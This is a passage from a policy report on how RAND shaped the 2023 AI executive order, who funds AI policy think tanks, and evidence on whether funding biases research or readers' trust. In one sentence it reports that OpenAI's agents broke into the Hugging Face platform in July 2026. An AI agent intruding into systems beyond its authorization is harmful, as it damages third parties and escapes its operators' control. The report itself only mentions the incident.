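RAND's staff had publicly proposed something very similar. In April, Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters and training runs. That Korean War-era law lets a president direct industry for national defense. The suggested threshold was 10²⁷ operations on single bits, a different unit from the one used later. In June, Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, suggested a threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations to a House committee. Alstott used the same figure in September, calling it several times larger than any system yet made. The October order relied on the same act and the same number.

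The match is striking but doesn't prove that RAND wrote the rule. A round number just above the largest existing models is a natural choice for a rule meant to cover the next generation but not the current one. In July, CNAS (2023) had proposed tracking large data centers and checking their customers, so these ideas were already circulating among several think tanks.

Better evidence comes from later statements, many of them collected in a hostile letter. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny, citing a *Politico* article from December 2023 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to the letter, Matheny had said days before the signing that RAND helped the White House draft the order. A RAND spokesperson then described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. *Politico* reported that a senior information scientist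 at RAND, which was Alstott's title, and other staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. It also reported unease inside RAND about the work.

Cruz's letter presents the order as part of a plan to censor Americans and attacks RAND's funding and its ties to AI companies, so it is weak evidence of anyone's motives. RAND's account and *Politico*'s agree that RAND gave the White House proposals that ended up in the order, but they differ on how much of the text RAND wrote. Cruz asked for a detailed explanation of RAND's role. Comparing RAND's drafts with the final order would settle how much it wrote, but the drafts are not public.

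This is more direct evidence of influence than exists for CSET and the chip controls. It is also harder to reconcile with RAND's statement that it does not advocate specific policies. RAND could reply that officials wanted technical help and that it would be strange to refuse. But someone who drafts a rule has gone beyond setting out options and, in Pielke's terms, is no longer an honest broker, at least for that rule.

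### What the White House adopted and dropped

Cruz wrote in his letter that the order captured all six recommendations in Alstott's testimony. At best, the order covered the same subjects. The table also includes a proposal that Matheny made in both of his 2023 testimonies.

| RAND witnesses' proposal | Executive order |
|---|---|
| Report very large computing clusters | Adopted, with a cutoff based on computing speed instead of the number of chips |
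| Check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Planned rules for foreign customers of American cloud companies |
| Require developers to protect model weights | Developers had to report what protection they had |
| Independent safety reviews that could hold back a model | Developers had to report the results of their own tests |
| Safe harbor for companies that share safety problems | None in the reporting rules |
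| Screen orders for synthetic genetic material | Required for purchases with federal research money |
| Safety controls built into AI chips | Not included |

The White House mostly took the proposals that gave the government information and weakened or dropped those that would have restricted companies. The most likely reason is that a president could use an existing law to demand reports, but Congress had not given any agency the power to stop a company from releasing a model. Industry opposition may also have contributed, though none of the public documents shows it.

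RAND's null result on biological attacks came too late to affect the order, which already required companies to report tests of that danger. The result did little to weaken the case for the requirement, because regular reports were a sensible way to find out when models would begin to help an attacker.

### What survived the order

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the first day of his new term, which ended the reporting requirement. Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders quickly, so brokers who work through them accept that a single election can undo the result.

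The revocation did not abolish the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test AI models, according to Fortune (2025). A month later, the magazine expected layoffs of up to 500 people at NIST and judged the institute "effectively done for anyway". In May, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role* (2025), the committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat asked the Commerce Department to give the institute a larger role, arguing that the country needed to understand China's progress in AI. In June the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it open.

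The order's computing threshold also remained in use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. State legislators could take the figure from the order without knowing that RAND's president had suggested it to a House committee two years earlier, so RAND's influence could last regardless of anyone's opinion of the organization.

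Screening of synthetic genetic material had support in both parties. In May 2025, a Trump order on biological research directed officials to revise the Biden administration's screening framework or replace it with something stricter. The 2023 order left out controls built into chips, but the Chip Security Act revives them in a milder form, as location checks.

The Trump administration has come closest to carrying out Alstott's boldest proposal, outside reviews that could hold back a model. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June 2026 called for voluntary government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Lawfare calls the result a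 licensing system in practice, though the order disclaims any licensing requirement. No public evidence links RAND to this system.

Alstott had compared such reviews to the way the Federal Aviation Administration checks rocket launches, with one agency in charge. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes a classified testing process shared by the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The cybersecurity agency has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials under the same administration.

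## Who pays for AI policy research

Anyone can check many of the sums behind Senator Cruz's attack on RAND's funding, usually in the funders' records. Charities such as RAND and CNAS file tax returns that give their revenue and spending, but the public copies leave out donors' names. Private foundations, however, must list the grants they pay, so it is often quicker to find a think tank's funders in foundations' records than in its own.

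The foundation money in this field comes mainly from Coefficient Giving, which nearly all the records list under its old name, Open Philanthropy. Its staff choose the grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, pays for most of them. Coefficient also funds other causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, up by more than half from the year before. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a university center that studies philanthropy, that more than $200 million of the 2025 money came from other donors.

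### Grants to CSET, RAND and CNAS

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended a founding grant to CSET of $55 million over five years, according to its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Open Philanthropy later added $8 million for general support. Another $38.92 million over three years followed, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. The three grants total $101.9 million. The *Washington Examiner* gives $97 million for 2019 to 2021, which equals the founding grant plus the $42 million increase that CSET announced. Either total averages about $14 million a year through 2025, slightly more than CNAS's entire budget.

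The *Examiner*'s claim that Open Philanthropy paid for almost all of CSET's budget looks right, though outsiders can't calculate an exact share because the center doesn't file its own tax return. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*, the foundation gave $2 million over two years from November 2019, about a fiftieth of Open Philanthropy's total. Hewlett's money was for Ben Buchanan's CyberAI program, so Open Philanthropy was not the only funder of the work that critics of his secondment cite.

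CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, presented the center's funding arrangement as a strength because it let researchers choose important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. That is an advantage over depending on one contract after another, but it also means the center could close if one donor withdrew its support.

Open Philanthropy's AI gifts to RAND began in April 2023, ten months after Matheny left the White House. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, the first was $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, which he used to start a technology policy training program and a research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists $10.5 million more in October, the month Biden signed the executive order. The dates alone don't establish whether the money was connected to RAND's work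 on the order.

Smaller gifts followed on the same terms. RAND received $2.5 million in April 2024, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, and $6 million for its Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists four uses for the $2.5 million gift of May 2025: the training program, RAND's graduate school, a new center for research on China, and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. RAND received $10 million for AI evaluation in September 2025, according to Longterm Wiki.

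These six gifts total $37 million, not counting a July 2024 gift that the funder mentions without giving the amount there. Open Philanthropy gave another $14 million for biosecurity, also for Matheny to allocate. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who funds much AI safety work, gave $1 million in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, the two Open Philanthropy AI gifts to RAND with known dates and amounts came to $13 million, or 2.5 percent of RAND's total revenue. Contributions are a better comparison because they pay for much of the work that no client ordered. RAND received $32.7 million in contributions that year, so the gifts made up about 40 percent, assuming that RAND booked each one as a contribution in the year of the award.

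The next year RAND's contributions nearly tripled, to $96.7 million. Revenue from contracts and grants stayed flat, so all of RAND's growth that year came from contributions. Open Philanthropy gave at least 13 percent of them, a smaller known share than the year before, and it is not clear who gave the rest. RAND notes that one unnamed donor had promised roughly $35 million, about 68 percent of the contributions it had yet to receive. None of the gifts above is that large, so either the donor is not Open Philanthropy or the list of its gifts is missing a large one.

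The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) received $5.1 million over three years from July 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*. Good Ventures also reports a later grant of $8.3 million over another three years. Tax filings in Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc* show a 2023 payment of $1.53 million, or about 11 percent of that year's budget. The later grant averages $2.8 million a year, about a fifth of a budget the size of 2023's.

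Coefficient's share of CNAS's income, even at a fifth, understates how much its money matters to the institute's work on AI. If CNAS's seven programs were all the same size, the one that does most of that work would cost about $1.9 million a year, less than the later grant provides. Coefficient may therefore be paying for most of what CNAS publishes on AI.

Grants to other university centers are often much smaller. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation received $365,361 to study hypothetical scenarios about AI and strategic stability, meaning whether nuclear powers would still be deterred from attacking each other. The figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI and Strategic Stability*, which marks the entry as having failed its source check, so it needs confirming.

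Very few people chose these grants. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, was the investigator for CSET's first two grants and recommended at least three of the grants to RAND. Those five grants total $78.5 million, and all went to organizations that Matheny ran or had recently run.

### The stake in Anthropic

Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook and was a major investor in the first funding round of the AI developer Anthropic, which raised $124 million in early 2021. Open Philanthropy launched CSET two years before that, so it can't have created the center to help Anthropic. However, the $38.9 million grant to CSET and all the AI gifts to RAND came after Moskovitz's investment.

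In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, which had reportedly grown to about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer profits personally if Anthropic does well, but the charity has more to give away when the company's value rises. Someone worried that grants might favor Anthropic would find this better than personal ownership but would probably prefer that the charity sell the shares.

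The stake's present value can only be estimated. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at close to $1 trillion in September 2026. Investors had valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion in September 2025. The same shares would now be worth about $8 billion if the $500 million figure is based on the March 2025 valuation, or a little under $3 billion if it is based on the September 2025 one. Both estimates are too high if Anthropic has issued new shares since then or the charity has sold some of its own.

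### Berger's projection

AI companies' owners may give much more money in the future. Coefficient Giving's CEO, Alexander Berger, told Semafor in September that he expected new giving "in the ballpark of $40-ish billion dollars a year" if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). That would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but less than a tenth of American philanthropy.

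The arithmetic comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Spending 10 percent of that each year gives $37 billion. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent a year, which would give $18.5 billion. The projection also covers giving to all causes. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, rightly treats it as a model's output and not a commitment. Anthropic amended its registration statement for a listing in November 2026, so at least one of the conditions was closer to being met.

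If donors gave 1 percent of such a sum to think tanks working on AI, they would be giving $400 million a year, about four times what CSET received from Open Philanthropy in total and nearly thirty times the CNAS budget. Organizations with 50 staff could not absorb that much money quickly, so there would probably be many new ones.

Smith calls Coefficient a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the money. Berger replied that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has basically no idea how much it will receive, because the donors are individuals who will decide for themselves.

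Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on what those companies are worth. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, is already an example close to policy research. OpenAI asked it to help analyze a July 2026 breach in which OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Berger told Smith that this infrastructure clearly would not exist without philanthropy, and that regulators might later hire the people it trains. CSET alumni had already followed a similar path into the White House.

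### Governments and defense firms

Government funding is still much larger, at least at RAND. Federal agencies supplied $328 million of RAND's $514 million in receipts in fiscal 2024, or 64 percent, according to Legis1. Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* (2025) attributes $171 million of RAND's contract revenue to defense and $92 million to civilian agencies. Defense agencies therefore pay RAND more than four times as much in one year as the total of Open Philanthropy's known AI gifts to it since 2023. Officials have leverage too, and the Trump administration canceled federal contracts on a large scale in 2025.

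The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for less military intervention, collects such figures for foreign policy think tanks in its Think Tank Funding Tracker. The table gives minimum totals since 2019, in millions of dollars, from a copy of the tracker dated March 2026. A dash means the think tank was not among the ten largest recipients.

| Think tank | US government | Foreign governments | Pentagon contractors |
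|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 1,737.5 | 18.5 | 1.0 |
| Atlantic Council | 10.8 | 25.3 | 12.8 |
| CNAS | 4.9 | 3.2 | 8.1 |
| Brookings | – | 18.5 | 3.9 |
| CSIS | – | 2.2 | 6.2 |

CNAS took $1.42 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024, the second-largest amount among think tanks that disclose their donors, according to Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*. That is nearly as much as Good Ventures gave it in 2023. Northrop Grumman and the State Department had each given at least $500,000 in fiscal 2020, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*. An official reading a CNAS paper on military AI therefore has to consider the interests of both Coefficient, which worries about AI's dangers, and the defense firms, which may hope to sell AI to the military.

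### Technology companies

AI and chip companies give money to general-purpose think tanks whose analysts also write about AI. Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026) lists Amazon, which sells cloud computing and is a large investor in Anthropic, as giving Brookings between $500,000 and $999,999 in the year to June 2025. The Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services in the same range, and Coefficient Giving, the embassy of the United Arab Emirates and the Defense Department at $1 million or more.

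Amazon and the chip designer Qualcomm each gave CSIS at least $250,000. Google, Microsoft and ASML each gave between $100,000 and $249,999. ASML has a direct interest in chip export controls, and CSIS has published analysis of allied governments' legal powers over such exports. CSIS publishes a list of its funders, but most readers of that analysis won't have looked it up.

OpenAI pays for policy research more directly. On August 17, 2026, it announced $1 million in grants, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, more than 400 people and organizations had applied, and the researchers could challenge the company's assumptions. There are 14 winning projects, according to *PPI in Semafor* (2026), a page by the Progressive Policy Institute, which received one of the grants. Others went to the American Enterprise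 Institute (AEI), the Tax Foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and organizations in Europe, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea. Semafor reports that the conservative AEI will study AI's disruption of the American workforce with the liberal Urban Institute.

The average grant is about $71,000 in cash, which would pay for roughly four months of a researcher who costs $200,000 a year. No established think tank depends on a grant of that size. The call for proposals may matter more, because more than 400 applicants spent time writing research plans on OpenAI's theme of opportunity and resilience. NVIDIA's joint report with SCSP on AI and workers is on a similar subject, which is safer for an AI company than whether to slow development.

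Companies spend far more on other ways to influence policy. Da Costa reports in *OpenAI Secretly Funded Child Safety Coalition Pushing AI Age Laws* that OpenAI pledged up to $10 million to a coalition campaigning for a California law on children's use of AI. According to Futurism, organizers of other groups in the coalition said nobody had told them that OpenAI had founded, funded and directed it, and at least two organizations withdrew their support when they found out. Before the 2026 midterm elections, AI companies, their executives and their investors gave over $180 million to political groups tied to the industry, according to the Campaign Legal Center. OpenAI's research grants, including the credits, come to about 1 percent of that.

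### How much think tanks disclose

American law does not require think tanks to name their funders. CNAS publishes its donors' names every year, along with its tax returns and audited accounts. It says it generally refuses anonymous gifts but makes exceptions for individuals, and that it takes nothing from social-welfare groups engaged mainly in politics. RAND also publishes its tax returns, and posted its fiscal 2025 return in July (RAND, 2026). Brookings names most large donors, but at least four anonymous donors gave it a total of $4 million or more in the year to June 2025.

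Donors' shares of a think tank's funding are also hard to calculate when it discloses gifts in ranges. Coefficient's gift to the Atlantic Council could be $1 million or $10 million, since the top band has no upper limit.

The Quincy Institute's 2025 brief *Big Ideas and Big Money* scored 50 think tanks on five yes-or-no questions about disclosure, and nine got full marks. By 2026 the institute's tracker covered 75 think tanks, about 40 percent of which disclosed no donors. According to the institute, AEI is among those that disclose none, so the public knows about its OpenAI grant only because OpenAI announced it.

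The Think Tank Funding Tracker is useful but doesn't fit AI policy very well. According to its *About* page, it relies on what think tanks report about themselves and counts money from foreign governments, the US government and defense contractors. It doesn't count foundations, so Coefficient's money does not appear in the totals. A think tank funded entirely by gifts from an AI developer with no defense contracts would show zero in all three categories. Quincy also has a stake in how people read the data, since it published the 2026 update as a possible explanation for think tanks' support of a war that Quincy opposed. Showing whether money changes what researchers find would require other evidence.

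### What the records leave out

Grant records seldom include the conditions attached to the grants. As of September 2025, foundations and other private funders had promised RAND $20.4 million that it could not yet count as revenue because it had not met the conditions, up from $11.7 million a year earlier, according to its accounts. Conditions can include performance targets and limits on RAND's discretion over the money. Many are probably routine, such as finishing a study on time, but outsiders cannot tell which.

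CNAS insists on full control of its content and also says that it uses money in accordance with donors' wishes. Both can be true, because a donor who can't change the findings may still choose the subject of a study. An official would need the grant agreement to see how narrowly the donor had defined that subject.

Funders' explanations have also become shorter. In 2014 Good Ventures gave RAND $103,000 for a report on marijuana laws in Vermont. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* explains why the funder expected the report to be useful, what might go wrong, and how the idea had come to the funder through another grantee. It also describes RAND's rates as fairly high. The $10.5 million gift of October 2023 was about a hundred times larger, but its public description is a short list of uses with little explanation of why the funder chose them. RAND staff had reviewed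 the Vermont page before publication and evidently accepted that much candor.

Donor lists also can't show what happens between a funder and a think tank after the money arrives. The Human Rights Foundation gives the example of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank whose top donors included the United Arab Emirates, a close Saudi partner. The center had considered calling on the US government to impose specific punishments on Saudi Arabia, but its published statement recommended only that Washington "take additional steps to reassess" the relationship. The foundation doesn't claim to know whether the donor was the reason, though drafts and emails might show whether it was.

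There is no public list of the research that funders turned down. OpenAI has named the 14 projects it chose, but a list of the several hundred it rejected would reveal more about its preferences. The Vermont page is unusual because it records a failed search for money. Beau Kilmer, who led the RAND study, told the funder that he had asked other foundations for money and got none. Vermont had found only $20,000 for a study that Kilmer thought would cost at least $123,000, so without the grant the state would have hired someone cheaper. No one can count the AI proposals that fail for lack of money, or those that researchers never write because no likely funder would want them.

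## Whether funding changes findings or trust

A list of donors cannot show whether their money changed what researchers found, or whether learning about the money made readers trust the findings less. These are separate questions, since readers may believe a report that a donor slanted or distrust an honest one because of who paid for it.

### Drug trials

Medicine has the best evidence on whether money changes findings, because thousands of trials test much the same thing, whether a treatment works, and most of them list their funders. In 2017, Cochrane, an international network that pools medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review that combined 75 papers comparing company-funded trials of drugs and devices with trials funded by others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and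 the Body of Medical Science*.

Cochrane found that company-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the company's product worked (95 percent range 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent trials found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-funded trials would, and the same comparison for favorable conclusions gives about 67. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. It had only four papers on side effects, and the range was too wide to support a conclusion.

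The conclusions of company-funded papers also matched their own results less often than those of other papers, which matters for officials who read only the summary. Checking the methods would not have exposed the problem, because company-funded trials were as sound as the others on the standard measures and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment).

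Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Companies pay for expensive trials of drugs they already expect to work, and a public funder may prefer to test doubtful ones. Companies can also widen the gap without falsifying data, by choosing a weak rival treatment for comparison or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished.

Later studies mostly agree. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92 percent of trials funded by industry alone favored the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent of trials funded partly by industry. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of infant formula additives, found no significant link between funder and conclusion, but it had too few independent trials to rule out chance. In that review, 32 of the 40 industry trials (80 percent)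 were positive, compared with 7 of the 11 trials that declared other funding (64 percent). The ratio of 1.26 is almost the same as Cochrane's.

The gap between industry-funded and other studies is much wider where researchers have more freedom. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) combined medical reviews published between 1998 and 2023. Among observational studies, in which researchers analyze what happened to people without assigning treatments, the odds of a significant result that suited the sponsor were 22.4 times higher with industry funding. The difference was far smaller among randomized trials, as one would expect if strict methods limit what a sponsor can gain, though a few unusual papers may have inflated the 22.4 figure. Think tank reports on AI risk have no fixed protocol. Their writers choose the scenario, the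 evidence and how much weight to give the worst case, so funding has more room to influence the findings than in a drug trial, and its influence is much harder to measure.

### Tobacco, electricity and corporate charity

In 1954 American cigarette companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with public health researchers. They also set up a body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund independent science. By 1986 the council could cite more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) retells this history and notes that these figures were accurate. Much of the science was also good.

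The council achieved its aims through its choice of projects. Lawyers decided what to fund more often than scientists did, and they turned down proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, such as the basic biology of cancer. Some went to studies that might blame lung cancer on other causes, such as keeping pet birds. Reading the 2,600 papers one by one would not have revealed the companies' motives, which became public only decades later, through documents that emerged in litigation.

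The habit seems to have lasted. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Hemmerich and colleagues, who found that opponents of federal tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources with conflicts of interest and sources that had not been peer reviewed.

Energy companies have used charity in a similar way. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the Energy and Policy Institute published ten case studies in 2019 of utilities that had used philanthropy to "manipulate politics, policies, and regulation". Selected cases can't show how common the practice is. The institute also gets its money from charities that support conservation and climate action, so readers who discount the utilities' grantees should discount the institute a little too.

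*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) provides systematic evidence on corporate giving by linking companies' charitable grants to the comments that nonprofits sent to US federal agencies between 2003 and 2016. When a company commented on a proposed rule, its recent grantees tended to send similar comments. When grantees also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment. An official who saw a company and a seemingly independent charity make the same point would reasonably treat them as separate sources, and usually couldn't find out about the grant. Like agencies' citations of comments, this similarity is better evidence that agencies paid attention to the comments than that the comments influenced the rules.

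Most corporate charity is probably not politically motivated. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 6.3 percent of it may be, which is still about a third of what companies spend on federal lobbying.

### Selecting people who already agree

When a company's grantees echo its views, the company may have bought their support, or it may have funded charities that already agreed with it. Economists call the second possibility a selection effect.

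Suppose 100 analysts each write one report on whether AI developers should need a license, and 30 of them favor licensing. A foundation that also favors licensing then funds 20 of those 30 to each write a second report. Now 50 of the 120 reports favor licensing, so the share in favor has risen from 30 percent to about 42 percent without any analyst changing their mind.

A funding effect, in which money changes what researchers ask, find or publish, could produce the same share of reports favoring licensing. If the foundation instead paid skeptics and 12 of them came to support licensing, 42 of 100 reports would favor it.

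| | Analysts in favor | Reports | Reports in favor | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No funder | 30 of 100 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Selection effect: 20 supporters write twice as much | 30 of 100 | 120 | 50 | 42% |
| Funding effect: 12 skeptics change position | 42 of 100 | 100 | 42 | 42% |

An official who reads the pile of reports can't tell the last two rows apart. Counting analysts instead would distinguish them at first. But the foundation's 20 grantees will hire assistants who share their views, and some of the other 80 analysts will run out of money and leave the field. After ten years, even a count of analysts would show a majority that the foundation helped create.

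The slant comes from how the foundation chooses grantees. If it had picked 20 analysts at random, about six would have favored licensing and the share would have stayed at about 30 percent. A foundation could also slant the reports unintentionally, by funding the analysts its staff find most sensible.

Rules against donors editing drafts can prevent some funding effects, but not selection, since the writers in the second row all wrote exactly what they believed. The remedy for selection is more funders with different views.

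Researchers can sometimes separate the influence of funding from that of shared views. In *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, DellaVigna and Hermle studied film reviews in newspapers and magazines whose owners also owned film studios. A *Wall Street Journal* critic might praise a 20th Century Fox film because News Corp owned both, or because the paper's critics liked that kind of film. After matching reviewers by their tastes, they found no sign that ownership biased the reviews. A conflict of interest therefore doesn't always produce bias. Unlike analysts of AI catastrophe, however, film critics have a record to protect, since they review hundreds of films that readers can see for themselves.

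### What analysts at think tanks admit

Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas looked for funding effects in think tanks that work on nuclear weapons, a field that, like AI risk, involves rare disasters and a fairly small circle of experts. *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, their article for general readers, reports that all 45 leading foreign policy think tanks in their sample had taken money from contractors or governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. This figure is less damning than it sounds because they counted 39 governments as interested parties, including every NATO member at the time, so a small grant from the Danish foreign ministry was enough. Contractors involved in nuclear weapons had given money to 58 percent of the think tanks.

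Every think tank had taken such money, so the researchers had no unfunded ones for comparison. They instead interviewed nine current or former analysts and four people who managed grants. Their full study, *No such thing as a free donation?*, concludes that this funding affects intellectual freedom and describes how.

Direct censorship was rare, but one researcher resigned after a director canceled a project, reportedly under pressure from its main funder. All but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to censoring themselves. A contractor's grant manager said the company had little interest in grantees' research and hoped they would think twice before contradicting its interests. One analyst thought having several donors protected a think tank's freedom, but another said donors with conflicting interests forced staff to water everything down to a bland consensus.

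The researchers concluded that a third mechanism, the selection effect, mattered most. Donors decide which people and subjects to fund, so analysts with orthodox views thrive and may sincerely believe everything they write.

Thirteen interviews can show that these things happen, but not how often. The researchers found some interviewees through other interviewees, which could easily have skewed the sample toward dissatisfied people. They also didn't compare any reports, so the study can't show how much the 45 think tanks' output would have differed with other donors.

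### Technology companies and research on AI

The most cited count of company funding for AI research is still Abdalla and Abdalla's. They searched the websites and published CVs of tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 percent) had received such money at some point, as had 19 of the 33 (58 percent) who had published on the ethics of AI.

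The funding of another 118 professors was unknown, so the true share could be anywhere from 29 to 73 percent, depending on how many of them had taken company money. Of the 83 AI professors with known funding, 48 had taken company money, which is also 58 percent, so the higher figure for ethics isn't a sign that companies target their critics. Companies fund people who work on AI, and some of those people also write about ethics.

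Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, so their figures show only an opportunity for influence. They say they can't prove intent, since nobody has seen the technology companies' files as lawyers saw the tobacco companies', but they think money can bias research without intent. They note that Google itself argued this way when it questioned a watchdog group's findings because Oracle, a rival, was among the group's funders.

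For *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think tank staff and grantmakers. They asked how industry might bring about regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve those it is meant to regulate. In ten interviews, people named influence over academia as an important channel, and in three, people thought think tanks were vulnerable to the same influence. Most interviewees did not believe that AI companies had already captured American policy, and more feared weak rules than rules that would shut out small competitors.

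A former congressional staffer said companies can support people whose sincere commitments happen to match their own, "rather than paying them to change their view". Advisory posts, endowed chairs and money to release professors from teaching all select for agreement in this way, and each can leave a professor's independence intact.

Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They studied only the influence of companies. The lead author was a fellow at RAND, whose Technology and Security Policy Center did the work with gifts from unnamed RAND supporters. Open Philanthropy has donated to the center. One of the paper's recommendations is more independent funding for universities and think tanks, and a foundation would describe its own grants that way. The recommendation may well be right, and there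 is no sign that a donor asked for it. But a study of philanthropic influence would have been just as useful, and RAND's donors would have had less reason to want one, so the paper is a fair example of how hard the effects of funding are to see.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news coverage of large AI events for signs of corporate influence. They identified 27 patterns, many of them familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh. Because the list comes from news stories, it doesn't show how well any of the techniques worked.

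### How much trust a funder costs

Barrios and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment on whether readers care who paid for research. In late 2023 they surveyed 1,500 American adults and two groups of economists, one drawn from the profession's elite networks. Each person read nine short descriptions of research findings and said how much they believed each one. They then learned of a randomly assigned conflict of interest and said how much it changed their trust.

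Trust fell by 28 percent on average when there was a conflict of interest. In the economics examples, it fell by 34 percent among the public, 29 percent among ordinary economists and 25 percent among elite economists. These percentages depend on the researchers' choice to count "somewhat" less trust as a 20 percent drop and "seriously" less as a 50 percent drop, so the comparisons between kinds of conflict are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

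| What readers learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The company that supplied the data could review the paper | −52% |
| The author took a consulting fee from an interested company | −40% |
| The author took a research grant from an interested company | −34% |
| The author belonged and gave money to a political party | −17% |
| The company that supplied the data had waived its right to review | +12% |

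The size of the payment made little difference to trust. A consulting fee of $10,000 lowered trust by 37 percent, and a fee of $1 million lowered it by 44 percent. The funder's control mattered far more. A think tank that wants readers to trust it would therefore do better to publish the terms of its grants, especially who can see and change drafts, than to add more dollar amounts to its donor list.

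The design probably inflated the numbers. People who rate a finding, learn something bad about its author, and are then asked whether their trust has changed can guess what the survey is about. The team told them its purpose anyway, so that everyone had the same information. In January 2026 the researchers registered a follow-up with 20,878 people in the AEA RCT Registry, the economists' register of planned trials. Each person will see one finding, with or without a disclosure, and will not have to revise an earlier answer.

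Behavior seems to change less than stated trust, as in some of the experiments on source names. Barrios and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Leuz and colleagues examined a University of Chicago list of important new research for family doctors. Disclosing a conflict of interest made a paper 7 to 16.5 percent less likely to get onto the list.

### Whether disclosure helps readers correct for bias

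A useful disclosure would lead readers to discount a paper by about as much as the money distorted it. Barrios and colleagues tested whether this happens, using one of the few cases where somebody has measured the distortion. In 2021, Fabo and colleagues found that papers by central bank staff reported larger benefits from quantitative easing (buying bonds to stimulate an economy) than papers by outsiders did. When Barrios and colleagues put these estimates into their model, it implied a drop in trust close to the one survey respondents reported. This is encouraging, but it is a single case and the model rests on its own assumptions.

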